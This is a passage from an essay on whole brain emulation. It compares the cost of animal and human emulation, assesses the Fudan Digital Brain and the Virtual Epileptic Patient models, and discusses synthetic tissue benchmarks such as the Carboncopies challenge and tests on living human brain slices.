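| Mouse | 0.1% | 19 | 11 |

The gaps are calculated for equal budgets and equal emulation speeds. In the same estimates, spending $1 billion on the computer instead of $1 million brings a human emulation forward by 19.1 or 11.1 years. This equals the mouse's entire lead, because a thousand times the money buys a thousand times the computing power. A sponsor with $1 billion could therefore start a human emulation in the same year that a laboratory with $1 million could first afford a mouse emulation. Running the human emulation a hundred times slower than real time would reduce the processing power needed by another factor of 100 and bring it forward by roughly 7 to 13 more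 years, although the computer would need just as much memory.

Small brains are also cheaper to scan. According to an Asimov Press essay, a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that correcting the tracings by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. The essay estimates that the whole job could now take about five years and $100 million, thanks to better microscopy, automated proofreading and a method from the non-profit E11 Bio that uses protein "barcodes" to make neurons light up in different colours. A human brain has more than 2,000 times the volume of a mouse's, so scanning and tracing one would cost over $200 billion if the cost rose in proportion.

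The difficulty of neural models, by contrast, has little to do with brain size. Suppose the missing piece is a rule for inferring a synapse's strength from its appearance. Given the scans and enough computing power, a program could apply a rule for mouse synapses to any number of mice, and a rule for human synapses to a whole brain as easily as to a cubic millimetre. If researchers found the human rule last, they might already have had a human scan in storage for years.

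Suppose, using invented dates, that computers are ready for a mouse emulation in 2026 and a human one in 2036, and that brain scans are ready in 2031 for a mouse and 2043 for a human. If good models arrive in 2030, the first mouse emulation comes in 2031 and the first human one in 2043, which leaves twelve years to work on animal emulations. If good models arrive in 2045, mouse and human emulations both become possible that year.

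In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computing power and money for large scanning facilities were most likely to hold emulation back, in which case animals would be emulated first. Scanning a human may still be the slowest part, but processing power is now less of an obstacle, so modelling looks more likely than computing to arrive last. Extra money is also less likely to fix modelling. Sandberg and Bostrom note that funders can fairly easily buy more microscopes or processors, but that investment does less to close gaps in neuroscience.

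Sandberg and Bostrom cite the economist Robin Hanson on the potentially huge economic effects of human emulation, and expect large investors to take an interest once someone has demonstrated the key technologies. If the money arrived after researchers had solved the basic problems, it would go into scaling up existing small demonstrations. A company at that stage might be tempted to skip emulating mice, fearing that a year spent on them would let competitors get ahead.

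However, if modelling comes last, the computers and scanners needed for a human emulation would be more than adequate for animals. By the synapse counts in the table, a computer big enough for one human emulation could run about seven macaque emulations or a thousand mouse emulations. The only delay from an animal stage would be the time needed to record from the animals, scan them and check the results. The shrinking gap between animal and human emulation explains why someone might skip the animals, but it also removes one of the better reasons for skipping them, which is that an animal stage would add years of delay.

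### The Fudan model

The nearest thing to a human-scale model without an animal emulation before it is the Digital Brain, which has 86 billion neurons. Asimov Press calls it the closest thing yet to a "true human brain model", and also calls it "basic". Lu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, built it in roughly these steps:

1. They took MRI scans of Jianfeng Feng, the paper's corresponding author, and divided his brain into 23,863 cubes, or voxels, three millimetres on a side.
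2. They gave each voxel a number of neurons in proportion to its grey matter. A voxel in the cortex received about 830,000 on average.
3. They used diffusion MRI, which follows water as it moves along bundles of nerve fibres, to estimate how likely the neurons in one voxel were to connect to those in another.
4. They drew the individual connections at random from those probabilities, using a layered template inside each voxel of the cortex.
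5. They adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the model's activity matched Feng's functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of neurons.

The third and fourth steps fill in much that the scanner can't detect. Diffusion MRI shows that two regions are connected but not which way the signals travel. Lu and colleagues also assumed that all long-distance connections excite their targets and that only local ones inhibit. For the cortex template, the 2022 preprint by Lu, Du and colleagues, also titled *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, cites a map of the visual cortex of cats. The model therefore relied on data from cats, even though nobody had emulated a cat.

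The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire units, the same simple kind as in the fruit fly model that predicted feeding and grooming. The human model has 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 560 per neuron, while Lu and colleagues note that a real human neuron can have up to 10,000. The model leaves out learning, the delays between neurons, and many kinds of receptor and ion channel.

Even with these savings, the simulation needed 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). One second of brain time took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about seven times a second, and 118.8 seconds when they fired about thirty times a second. Asimov Press reports a run of about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of real speed, which would take around ten hours. Lu and colleagues estimate from their own tests that ten times as many synapses would need about nine times the hardware, or roughly 126,000 of these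 GPUs. That is a lot of hardware, but each GPU is modest, with 16 gigabytes of memory.

Lu and colleagues checked the code before comparing the model with a brain. They placed a small test network inside the large one and ran a copy of it separately on ordinary processors. Over one second, the spikes in the two versions matched to the millisecond. But with one-millisecond time steps, the model's voltages after one second differed by about 5% from those computed with steps a thousand times shorter, and the error grew in longer runs. They considered this acceptable because the fMRI data they were fitting had a new measurement every 0.8 seconds.

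The researchers used correlations to compare the model with Feng's brain, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. The main results need to be separated by how much of the answer the researchers had already given the model.

| What they compared | Correlation | Had they fitted the model to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain at rest | 0.93 | Yes |
| Visual input region during a picture task | 0.98 | Yes |
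| Whole brain during the task | 0.53 | Only the input region |
| Cerebellum during the task | 0.79 | No |
| Subcortex during the task | 0.37 | No |
| Brainstem during the task | 0.35 | No |
| Feng's ratings of the pictures | 0.575 | Partly, through the formula that produced the ratings |

The figure most likely to impress people, 0.93, is the weakest evidence. The researchers kept adjusting the model's synapses to follow a resting scan, then compared the model with that same scan, so a good match shows that the fitting worked.

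The picture task was a fairer test. Feng rated how pleasant he found each of thirty pictures, from 0 to 10. The researchers worked out which input currents would reproduce the activity in Feng's primary visual cortex, and injected those currents into the model instead of showing it the pictures. The activity then spread through the rest of the model. They converted the result into ratings with a formula trained on Feng's real brain activity and answers.

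So the match of 0.575 comes partly from information taken from Feng's brain at the start and a formula fitted to Feng at the end. It still counts as a result, because the signal had to pass through the model's wiring in between. Regions with more connections to the visual input region also tended to match better, as we would expect if the wiring contributed to the match. To find out whether Feng's own wiring mattered, someone would have to repeat the test with wiring from another person's scan.

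The Digital Brain is still a simulation of Feng's brain rather than an emulation, because it lacks the accurate connectome that Zanichelli and colleagues require at minimum. Its neurons and synapses do not correspond to particular neurons and synapses in his brain. An fMRI signal from one voxel of cortex reflects the combined activity of hundreds of thousands of cells, and a vast number of different networks could produce the same signal. If Feng's memories are stored in the pattern of his synapses, the scan did not record them.

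Lu and colleagues list the biology missing from their model, accept that its activity may disagree with recordings from real neurons, and say that fitting fMRI at the level of voxels is of limited use for showing the model's scientific value.

A human-sized model also isn't necessarily more advanced than a mouse-sized one. Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation* describes a model with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which a team ran on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer using biological data from the Allen Institute. That is about 2,600 synapses per neuron, more than four times as many as in the Fudan model. The Fudan group used its computing power for size and the Fugaku team used it for detail, but an emulation of a human needs both.

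The Fudan model does support a premise of the argument about timing. Computers can already run a spiking network with as many neurons as a human brain, though slowly and with too few synapses, although no one has yet emulated even a fly. The missing parts are the scan of the synapses and the knowledge of how to interpret it, and more GPUs won't supply either.

### Models of epilepsy patients

Epilepsy surgeons use personal brain models for the much narrower purpose of finding the tissue where a patient's seizures begin, called the epileptogenic zone. When drugs don't stop the seizures, surgeons may try to remove this tissue, but it is often hard to find. According to *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, a page from EBRAINS, a European organisation that provides tools for brain research, about 40% of drug-resistant patients still have seizures after surgery, and the success rate has barely improved in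 more than 50 years.

The Virtual Epileptic Patient is a model meant to help surgeons find the area where a patient's seizures start. According to Freethink, the model's developers begin with a virtual network based on the brain and adapt it to one patient using MRI and recordings from the scalp and from electrodes inside the brain. They then simulate the patient's seizures, look for that area, and try out operations on the model before a surgeon removes anything.

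This is human-first modelling that directly benefits the person being modelled, and the model can be checked against the patient's own seizures. But its finest detail is about one square millimetre of brain, which contains a great many neurons. It doesn't represent individual cells or synapses, so it can't be tested at that level. That may be good enough for its purpose, since a model can find where seizures begin without containing any of the patient's memories.

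Lia Domide, whose software company Codemart works on the related Virtual Brain Twin project, told EBRAINS that people now see a patient's digital twin as an ethical "guinea pig". The description is reasonable for a model this coarse, because there is no good reason to think it can suffer. It would not be reasonable for an accurate emulation of a patient, because trying out ten operations on the emulation might mean performing ten operations on someone.

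An earlier test on past patients gave the developers some encouragement. Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* reports on false positives, places that the model identified as part of the zone but that did not match the clinical reference. In patients who still had seizures after treatment, these made up 40.7% of the model's positives on average, a larger share than in the other patients. The researchers suggest that some of them were diseased tissue that the surgeons had left behind. That may be true, but these patients may also have been harder to treat for the same reasons that they were harder to model, and data from past operations can't easily distinguish the two explanations.

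The EPINOV trial should give a better answer, because it changes what surgeons know before they operate. Veeva's *Improving epilepsy surgery management and prognosis using virtual epileptic patient software VEP*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes a randomised study of 356 participants in which surgeons can use the model to plan treatment for only one of two groups. The trial is open label, so people know which group each patient is in, which could bias how surgeons treat patients and how everyone judges the outcome. According to Physics World, the sites are eleven epilepsy centres in France.

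At a conference in December 2025, researchers presented early findings and two case studies from the trial. In the second case, the model indicated that removing a smaller piece of brain could have stopped the patient's seizures. Nobody can check this, because the surgeons didn't perform the smaller operation. EBRAINS expects the evaluation phase to end in late 2026, after which a team in Marseille will continue the analysis. If patients in the group with the model do better, that will be good evidence that the model helps surgeons, but it won't show that the model's internal workings match the patient's brain, which the trial isn't designed to test. The commercial version will need its own validation before hospitals can use it.

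## Testing the method on computer-generated brain tissue

The Fudan model and the epilepsy models can't be checked neuron by neuron, because nobody knows what all the individual neurons and synapses in a living person's brain are like. Researchers could test the method against a known answer, without using an animal, by generating the tissue on a computer. One program grows a virtual piece of brain, and another produces simulated microscope images of it. The pipeline then has to reconstruct the tissue from the images. Researchers can count its mistakes because they know every connection in the original virtual tissue.

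Tests on computer-generated tissue are half of the proposal to replace the animal stages, and tests on living human slices are the other half. The people who develop this tissue mostly claim less for it than skipping animals would require. Carboncopies (2025), a newsletter from the Carboncopies Foundation, states that the goal is to develop methods faster, not to replace biological data.

### Phantom datasets

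Sandberg and Bostrom described the idea in one paragraph of the 2008 roadmap. They call the invented data "phantom datasets". (In medical imaging, a phantom is an object of known composition that technicians scan to check the scanner.) The test goes like this:

1. Grow a network. The roadmap's example is NETMORPH, a program from Koene that models how neurons extend their fibres as they develop. It produces a detailed shape for each neuron and a complete record of the connections.
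2. Cut the network into virtual slices, so that each fibre becomes a series of small outlines.
3. Run the reconstruction software on the slices, without the record of connections.
4. Compare the reconstructed network with the one that NETMORPH grew.

Sandberg and Bostrom would repeat this with many datasets to measure how reliable the software is. If it traces nineteen networks well and the twentieth badly, the average score could still look fine, but the twentieth network would be the most useful one to study.

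With real tissue, people have to trace the cells by hand to get the correct answers for a test, and sometimes they can't tell where one cell ends and the next begins. The organisers of CREMI, a contest in reconstructing circuits from electron microscope images, leave out pixels near the edges of cells when they score neuron tracing, because their own answers are imprecise there. Hand tracing also can't supply the strength of each synapse. In synthetic tissue the strengths are already known, so researchers can test whether software estimates them correctly from the images.

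A phantom dataset would also reveal connections the software misses because an axon branch fades from view just short of its synapse. The comparison would list each missing connection and its location, and the programmers could look at the images to see why the software stopped tracing the branch.

### The "gold standard" model

Phantom datasets test whether a pipeline recovers what is in the tissue. To find out how much of that detail an emulation needs, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a "gold standard" model, a simulation of some piece of brain at the highest possible resolution. Researchers would simplify it until its behaviour noticeably changed. They might start with neurons divided into hundreds of electrical compartments, cut these to ten, and then to one. If the network behaved the same with ten compartments per neuron but not with one, an emulation of that circuit would need some of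 the detail of each neuron's shape but not all of it.

The order in which researchers remove details can mislead them. A network can sustain a pattern of activity because its neurons keep exciting one another, or through after-depolarisation, which makes a neuron briefly easier to fire again after it has fired. Carboncopies' *Meaningful operations in core neuronal circuits* includes a practice circuit of each kind. If a network had both mechanisms, removing either one alone might change very little, and researchers could conclude that neither mattered. Twenty details form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations, so nobody will test every combination on a large model.

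The results also hold only for the conditions researchers test. For example, a chemical that matters only during sleep will look irrelevant in a model that is always awake.

### The Brain Emulation Challenge

Koene is now president of the Carboncopies Foundation, which has extended NETMORPH and included it in a set of programs called BrainGenix. The foundation plans to use BrainGenix for a public contest. Carboncopies' *The Brain Emulation Challenge* compares the contest to ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures that helped researchers improve computer vision by giving them all the same test.

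Carboncopies (2024) describes how a round would work. The organisers choose a function, such as recalling a whole pattern from part of it, and grow a circuit that performs it. They surround the circuit with other artificial tissue, such as glia and blood vessels, and simulate electron microscopy, calcium imaging and electrode recordings of the result. Entrants receive these measurements but not the circuit.

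Carboncopies' *Standardized Format For Challenge Submissions* specifies what entrants submit. For each neuron, they give its type, its position and the radius of its cell body. The two types are principal neurons, which excite their targets, and interneurons, which inhibit them. For each connection, they give the two neurons it joins, whether it excites or inhibits, and its strength.

The score depends most on whether the submitted circuit performs the hidden function. The organisers test this by giving it and the original the same inputs and comparing their behaviour. They also compare the wiring, and return a similarity score with a list of the changes needed to make the entrant's network match the original. Finer measures, such as how well each neuron was reconstructed, count for less. Carboncopies' *BrainGenix-EVM* adds further planned measures, including how well the firing of the two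 sets of neurons correlates, though some of these may not be working yet.

The tissue starts out very simple. Carboncopies' *Challenge Level 1* has a small number of neurons in otherwise empty space. There are two easily distinguished types of neuron, and no pair of neurons has more than one synapse between them. Each neuron has only a cell body and an axon, which connects directly to other cell bodies. *Challenge Level 2* adds dendrites, the branches on which most neurons receive their inputs, though every branch runs straight from one fork to the next. Its images cover a block 150 by 150 by 40 micrometres, about a thousandth of the volume of the largest human sample yet mapped at the level of synapses.

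The challenge has no results yet, so it provides no evidence that any pipeline can recover a hidden function. In mid-2024, Carboncopies said a proper launch was a few months away, and in December 2025 the challenge was still approaching launch. In October 2026, Carboncopies still listed the Level 1 data as "Not Yet Available". The Level 2 download is also disabled. Entrants can practise on a few circuits with public answers.

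An earlier contest suggests that it could be worth the wait. *Crowdsourcing the creation of image segmentation algorithms for connectomics* describes an open competition to separate the cells in electron microscope images. The winning team, which had never worked with such images, used a convolutional network, a kind of AI system for analysing pictures. That approach became standard in the field. But better software probably stopped getting higher scores at some point, because the test set was small and the scoring had ambiguities. The organisers also later found that the scores depended too much on how thick a border the software drew around each cell. A contest on synthetic tissue could go wrong in the same way, with entrants improving their scores without getting better at analysing real brain tissue.

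### Scoring the wiring

Suppose a piece of synthetic tissue has 1,000 connections. A pipeline reports 930, of which 900 are real. It has missed 100 connections and invented 30. Two numbers describe this:

- **Recall** is the share of the true connections that the pipeline found: 900 / 1,000 = 90%.
- **Precision** is the share of the reported connections that are true: 900 / 930 ≈ 97%.

Researchers need both precision and recall. A program might have perfect precision but a recall of only 1% if it reported just its ten most certain connections, while connecting every neuron to every other would give it perfect recall and very low precision.

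High scores like these don't show which connections are missing. Suppose the 1,000 connections go to ten neurons, 100 to each. Every neuron has 80 excitatory inputs of strength 1 and 20 inhibitory inputs of strength 4, so excitation and inhibition cancel out when all the inputs are active. The cases in the table differ only in which 100 connections the pipeline missed, and they exclude the 30 invented connections.

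| Connections missed | Recall | Excitation per neuron | Inhibition per neuron | Net input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 100, in proportion from both kinds | 90% | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| 100, all excitatory | 90% | 70 | 80 | −10 |
| 100, all inhibitory | 90% | 80 | 40 | +40 |

The last three pipelines have the same recall, but one keeps the network balanced, one makes it slightly too quiet, and one leaves every neuron strongly driven to fire. Researchers should therefore report recall separately for each kind of connection, and preferably for each cell type.

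A perfect wiring score does not rule out a serious fault. One of the practice circuits in the challenge has five principal neurons and two interneurons. Its output neuron fires only when exactly one of two input neurons fires, a function known as "exclusive or". In a circuit of that size, each input could excite its own relay neuron, which in turn excites the output. Each input could also excite an interneuron that silences the other input's relay. When both inputs fire, the interneurons silence both relays, so the output does not fire.

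Suppose the pipeline finds all seven neurons and all eight connections, but makes the inhibitory connections too weak to silence the relays. Recall and precision are both 100%, and the model gives the right answer unless both inputs fire. If the two inputs rarely fired together in the recordings, an entrant comparing the model with them might never notice the error. The organisers would find it by testing all four input combinations, which is a good reason to make function the main part of the score. They can test every combination with seven neurons, but nobody could do so with a whole brain. How far a scan can determine activity is a larger problem.

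### Biology that the makers left out

Synthetic tissue is good for finding faults in tracing, in estimates of synapse strength and in software, but it can't reveal biology that its makers left out. If both they and the pipeline's developers forget a chemical signal, the pipeline can reconstruct the synthetic tissue perfectly and still fail on a real brain.

For example, the worm's neuropeptides can act outside synapses. A team that believed only synapses mattered would leave neuropeptides out of both the generated tissue and the model, so the model would get a perfect score. An experiment on a living worm could prove the team wrong, because a living worm has neuropeptides.

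The challenge's design makes this a practical concern. Carboncopies' *BrainGenix* lists one program that simulates neurons, another that takes virtual scans of them, and a third that converts scans into models for that same simulator. An entrant who used all three would run the reconstructed circuit on the same equations that produced the original. The submission format also has no field for neuropeptides, gap junctions, signal delays or learning rules, so an entrant who found evidence of one couldn't report it. None of this matters much for simple tissue, but Carboncopies intends some levels to include circuits that compute within the branches of a single neuron, and the published format can't describe those branches.

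The "gold standard" model has the same problem. Researchers can remove ion channels from it to test whether they matter, but they can't test gap junctions this way because the model doesn't include any.

Failures on synthetic tissue are therefore more informative than successes. A pipeline that can't recover a circuit from clean images of two cell types is unlikely to manage a human cortex, although software developed for densely packed real tissue might fail only because the synthetic neurons float in empty space. Success on synthetic data would give people some added reason to believe claims about real tissue. Carboncopies argues that it would add a lot, but the amount depends on how closely the synthetic tissue resembles real tissue, which researchers can learn only by studying real tissue.

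In the invented calculation with twenty assumptions, the chance that all were right was 36% without any tests. Suppose eight concern the pipeline and the other twelve concern biology. If tests on synthetic tissue cut the chance of error on each of those eight from 5% to 1%, the chance that all twenty hold rises to 0.99<sup>8</sup> × 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or about 50%. Even perfect tests on the eight would give only 54%. Animal stages gave 67% because they covered fifteen assumptions, including some about biology. The split between eight and twelve is a guess, and the twelve biological assumptions would be less likely to be wrong in a field that already understood the biology well.

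Another limit is that the makers can only build what they know how to design. They can hide an "exclusive or" circuit in the tissue, or a memory for seven places in a maze, but nobody knows how to design a synthetic mouse brain that gets hungry, explores and learns to avoid a cat. So synthetic tissue can't yet show whether a pipeline that works on small circuits also works on a whole animal. If someone did build such a brain, running it might raise the same worries about suffering as running an emulated animal.

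### How far the defenders' reply goes

Carboncopies acknowledges this objection in *Meaningful operations in core neuronal circuits*, saying that some of the challenge's assumptions about how neurons encode information are almost certainly wrong or incomplete. It says entrants should think of the tissue as coming from a newly discovered species, perhaps one related to humans, whose neurons might follow some unexpected rules. Methods for real brains will also have to cope with surprises, so the challenge can test whether they do.

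This is a good reply if the organisers surprise the entrants. They could generate a hundred pieces of tissue and give thirty gap junctions, ten an unusual learning rule, and five a chemical that changes how every neuron responds, without telling anyone which were which. A good pipeline would recover the odd circuits, or at least show that its model didn't fit the recordings, rather than produce a confident wrong answer. It would be very useful to know which of these a pipeline tends to do before anyone used it on a person.

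The people who write the hidden rules should not be the people who build the pipelines, and it would help if the rule writers disagreed with one another about neuroscience. Varying the rules protects against relying too heavily on a favourite theory, but the writers can only include rules that one of them has thought of, so it doesn't protect against something that no neuroscientist has discovered.

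Keeping entrants blind is hard. Carboncopies publishes a description of the features included in and excluded from the tissue at each level. That is sensible for beginners, who need to change one thing at a time, but no such list exists for a real brain. The BrainGenix code is also public, so entrants could generate as much practice tissue as they liked, with the answers, and train an AI system to recognise patterns specific to the generator. The final rounds would need private rules, and ideally a second generator that entrants had never seen.

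Realistic scanning noise would make the test of tracing much fairer. The 81,000 images at Level 2 total 3.6 gigabytes, or about 44 kilobytes each, while an uncompressed greyscale image of that size would take about a megabyte. They probably compress so well because much of each image is blank. Real sections are crowded with membranes, and they tear, fold, stain unevenly and sometimes go missing. The organisers could copy these defects from real scans, but they would have to match the pattern as well as the amount, since damage that mostly affects the thinnest fibres erases some kinds of connection more than others. Noise only makes the images harder to read, so it would not supply biology missing from the generated tissue, such as neuropeptides.

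Synthetic tissue could still show researchers whether a given kind of scan captures the biology they already know about. Suppose the tissue's makers add a protein that doubles the strength of some synapses but leaves no mark in electron microscope images. If every entrant fails to recover the circuit's function, and all succeed once the images include a label for the protein, the failure came from the images rather than the software. According to Carboncopies, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording argued at its February 2025 workshop that inferring function from brain data is fundamentally hard and may require molecular measurements. Testing a scan on synthetic tissue first would be much cheaper than discovering its limits after cutting up a human brain. Researchers would still need real tissue to learn whether the protein matters in people.

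Carboncopies' *Advancing Research and Development for Whole Brain Emulation* describes work by Zaccaria and colleagues (2026), who used light to make lab-grown neurons fire together, which strengthened the connections between them. This created a simple memory that the experimenters knew in advance, stored in real cells whose rules nobody had to invent. A pipeline that could find that memory in a scan would pass a test that synthetic tissue can't provide, although the memory is the only part of the wiring the experimenters know.

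## Testing human models against living human brain slices

The second half of the proposal to replace animals uses living human tissue, which contains whatever the makers of synthetic tissue forgot or never knew about. Surgeons sometimes have to remove a piece of apparently normal brain. A laboratory can cut the piece into slices, keep them alive and measure how the neurons respond to stimulation. If a model built from a scan of a slice then predicts those responses, the pipeline has worked on real human neurons without anyone emulating an animal or a person.

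### From the operating theatre to the dish

Most of the tissue comes from operations for epilepsy or brain tumours. The diseased part is often deep in the brain, so the surgeon removes some of the cortex, the folded outer layer, to reach it. *DuBois-Reymond prize lecture 2024* (Peng and Mittermaier, 2026) describes this "access tissue" as the closest available approximation to the healthy human brain. According to *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* (Eichler, Kruse and colleagues, 2025), researchers may use it only if the patient consents, the operation required its removal, nobody needs it for a diagnosis, and handling it doesn't make the operation much longer.

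The tissue has to stay cold and supplied with oxygen. Straehle, Galanis and colleagues (2026), in *The Freiburg framework for multimodal ex situ assessment of neural plasticity*, describe the routine at one German hospital. Staff immediately put the tissue into an oxygenated, artificial version of the fluid that surrounds the brain and get it to the laboratory within 15 minutes. A machine with a vibrating blade then cuts it into slices, typically about a quarter of a millimetre thick. Before any experiment, staff check one slice from each specimen under a microscope that can reveal tumour cells without staining or damaging the tissue.

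Neurons and synapses in acute slices, which researchers use soon after cutting, keep working for more than 24 hours, according to Peng and Mittermaier. Medical Xpress (2024) gives a limit of two days. For longer experiments, laboratories keep slices in a sterile incubator. *Interfacing with the Brain* reports that rodent slices can last many weeks this way, and human slices have also survived for days or weeks.

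The extra time lets researchers add genes to the neurons, including genes for optogenetics. *Optogenetic control of human neurons in organotypic brain cultures* (2016) measured how 31 neurons carrying a light-sensitive protein responded to blue light. The light produced a strong current and often made the neurons fire, so perturbation tests are possible in human tissue. But during two weeks in an incubator, neurons that have lost most of their inputs may form new connections, and a scan at the end would show the altered circuit.

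### The ideal test

A full test of the pipeline on one slice would go like this:

1. Record as many neurons as possible while stimulating them, first one at a time and then in combinations.
2. Lock the recordings away.
3. Fix the slice at once and scan the part that contains the recorded neurons.
4. Give the scan to a team that has not seen the recordings. The team builds a model from it, using only rules learned from other slices.
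5. Tell the team which neurons the experimenters stimulated, and have it publish a prediction for each response.
6. Compare the predictions with the recordings. Do the same for a second model, built from a scan of someone else's slice.

Unlike in the animal protocol, the modelling team gets no recordings to fit its model to. In this respect the slice test is harder than the animal test and closer to building a human emulation, where the team would have almost no recordings.

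The second model helps show whether a high score was too easy to get. If the experimenters record ten neurons, there are 90 possible connections, since each neuron could connect to nine others. In the part of human cortex that researchers have studied most, about 14% of possible connections exist, so about 13 of the 90 would be real. A model with no connections would be right about the other 77, or 86% of the total. A model of average human cortex might also predict the typical strength of a connection quite well. Only a model built from the right scan should predict which 13 connections are real.

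Slicing breaks many axons, but the scan shows the slice after the cutting, so the broken connections are missing from both the tissue and the model. The model only has to predict what the slice does in the dish, even if the same neurons behaved differently in the patient's head. A bigger problem is that some neurons near the cut surface may look healthy in the scan but have stopped working.

Nobody appears to have carried out the full sequence on human tissue. The nearest equivalent was done in a mouse. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes how researchers filmed neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched videos, then scanned the same cubic millimetre with an electron microscope. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports about 76,000 recorded neurons. The researchers also trained a model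 on the recordings, and it could predict the neurons' responses to new videos. But even this project, by far the largest of its kind, did not include building a model from the scan, which is the step that matters most for an emulation.

The Freiburg group comes closer in one way, because it combines electrical recording with electron microscopy in human tissue. But its electron microscope images usually cover blocks a few micrometres to a few tens of micrometres across, too small to hold two whole neurons and the connection between them. Straehle and colleagues chose small blocks so that they could compare many patients. Other groups have either recorded living human neurons or scanned a large piece of human tissue.

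### Recording from several neurons at once

The standard way to find a connection between two living neurons is the patch clamp. A researcher presses the tip of a fine glass pipette against a neuron and breaks through its membrane, and can then measure the cell's voltage and make it fire. If neuron A fires and the voltage in neuron B shifts a moment later, A connects to B. There are *n*(*n* − 1) possible connections among *n* neurons, so a researcher can test 56 with eight pipettes and 90 with ten.

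Campagnola, Seeman and colleagues (2021), in *Local Connectivity and Synaptic Dynamics in Mouse and Human Neocortex*, report 1,853 experiments of this kind at the Allen Institute, 208 of them on human tissue. They recorded from up to eight neurons at a time. They made each neuron fire eight times, at rates between 10 and 200 times a second, then four more times after a pause. This showed whether each connection grew stronger or weaker with use, and how fast it recovered. In the human slices, they tested 2,546 possible connections and found that 199 (7.8%) existed.

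Campagnola and colleagues estimated how many connections slice recordings miss. Correcting for axons severed in slicing raised their estimates of the peak connection rate in mouse cortex by only 5–10%, and correcting for neuron depth raised them by 5–20%. Correcting for electrical noise, which can hide weak signals, raised them by 30–50% for excitatory connections and up to threefold for inhibitory ones. If human recordings have similar gaps, a model could correctly predict a weak inhibitory connection and be scored as wrong because the experimenters had failed to detect it.

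A group at the Charité hospital in Berlin has collected more human data from a narrower area. *Electrophysiological classification of human layer 2–3 pyramidal neurons reveals subtype-specific synaptic interactions* (Planert, Mittermaier and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 1,479 pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, in tissue from 23 epilepsy patients. All the neurons came from the second and third of the cortex's six layers. The group tested 9,834 possible connections and found 1,419, or 14%. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 7.8%, because the two groups recorded different mixtures of cells. The Berlin group also filled the neurons with a dye-like marker to see their shapes afterwards.

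If each pipette on a ten-pipette rig makes a good contact 80% of the time, all ten will do so in only 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%, of attempts. The group built a system that washes a failed pipette in detergent and tries again, which raised the average number of neurons recorded at once from 7.9 to 9.2. With two rigs running in parallel, the group could test up to 700 possible connections in tissue from one person.

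Modellers can also check their models against statistics from these recordings. In *Directed and acyclic synaptic connectivity in the human layer 2-3 cortical microcircuit* (2024), Peng and colleagues measured how often two neurons connect to each other in both directions. If each direction has a 15.8% chance of a connection and the two are independent, both should exist in 0.158<sup>2</sup>, or about 2.5%, of pairs. The human data fitted this well, unlike earlier data from rodents. Closed loops, in which a signal could pass through several neurons and return to the first, were rarer than expected by chance. A model built from a scan of this kind of tissue should show the same patterns without being tuned to, though a model with the wrong individual connections could show them too.

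Some patterns vary a lot over short distances. The share of possible connections that were present ranged from 0 to 50% across groups of neurons, even within the same piece of tissue, so a pipeline tested on only one or two groups could do well or badly by luck. Other patterns seem to hold from person to person. Planert and colleagues sorted the neurons into four electrical types, and in 10 of 11 patients the connections within one type were stronger than those within another. This is encouraging because the slice test relies on rules learned from some people's tissue also holding in other people's.

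### The cubic millimetre of human cortex

The largest scan of human tissue at the level of synapses came from a different kind of experiment. In 2024, Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues at Harvard and Google published *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, which reconstructs a piece of cortex from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy. Her surgeon had removed it to reach her hippocampus. The researchers fixed the tissue rapidly after the operation, cut a strip 170 micrometres thick into 5,019 sections and imaged every section. The images take up 1.4 petabytes and show about 57,000 cells, most of them not neurons, and about 150 million synapses.

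Because the tissue was preserved in fixative, nobody can find out how its neurons behaved. Most axons that reach a neuron make only one or a few synapses on it, but Shapson-Coe and colleagues found rare cases with as many as 50. Such a connection looks as if it should be very strong. In a living slice, a researcher could have tested this by making the first neuron fire and measuring the effect on the second.

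The errors in the reconstruction are just as useful. The researchers checked a sample of axons by hand and found that the software had missed 11% of excitatory synapses and 35% of inhibitory ones, a real case of the uneven error in the invented example with ten neurons. The software labelled about 111 million synapses as excitatory and 39 million as inhibitory, a ratio of 2.9 to 1. After correcting for missed, false and mislabelled synapses, Shapson-Coe and colleagues estimate 102.5 million and 50.3 million, or about 2 to 1. A model built from the uncorrected map would therefore have much too little inhibition. The correction improves the totals but doesn't show where the missing synapses are.

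Tracing also needed many corrections. In the team's preferred version of the reconstruction, the 104 neurons that people had proofread needed an average of 257 corrections each where the software had joined separate cells and 504 where it had split one cell into pieces. At that rate, all of the roughly 16,000 neurons would need about 12 million corrections. The tissue also had flaws. *Ultrastructure of precapillary sphincters and the neurovascular unit* notes that its blood vessels had collapsed and that the ends of some support cells around them had swollen.

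Even so, scanning is probably not what prevents the ideal test. Campagnola and colleagues used slices 350 micrometres thick and looked for connections between neurons less than about 200 micrometres apart. A block 300 micrometres across and as deep as the slice would hold most of such a group. It would be about a thirtieth of the size of the Harvard and Google sample and contain roughly 500 neurons. Proofreading them all at the same rate would take nearly 400,000 corrections, which is a lot but not unreasonable, and newer AI tools should reduce the work. Getting a good scan from tissue that has spent hours in a dish with pipettes stuck into it may be harder.

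A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so scanning all of it at the same resolution would produce about 1.7 million petabytes of images. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a 2026 review, led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, which argues that measurement limits brain models more than computing does. The review expects simulations of individual people to use detailed scans of a few small regions, and statistics or MRI for the rest.

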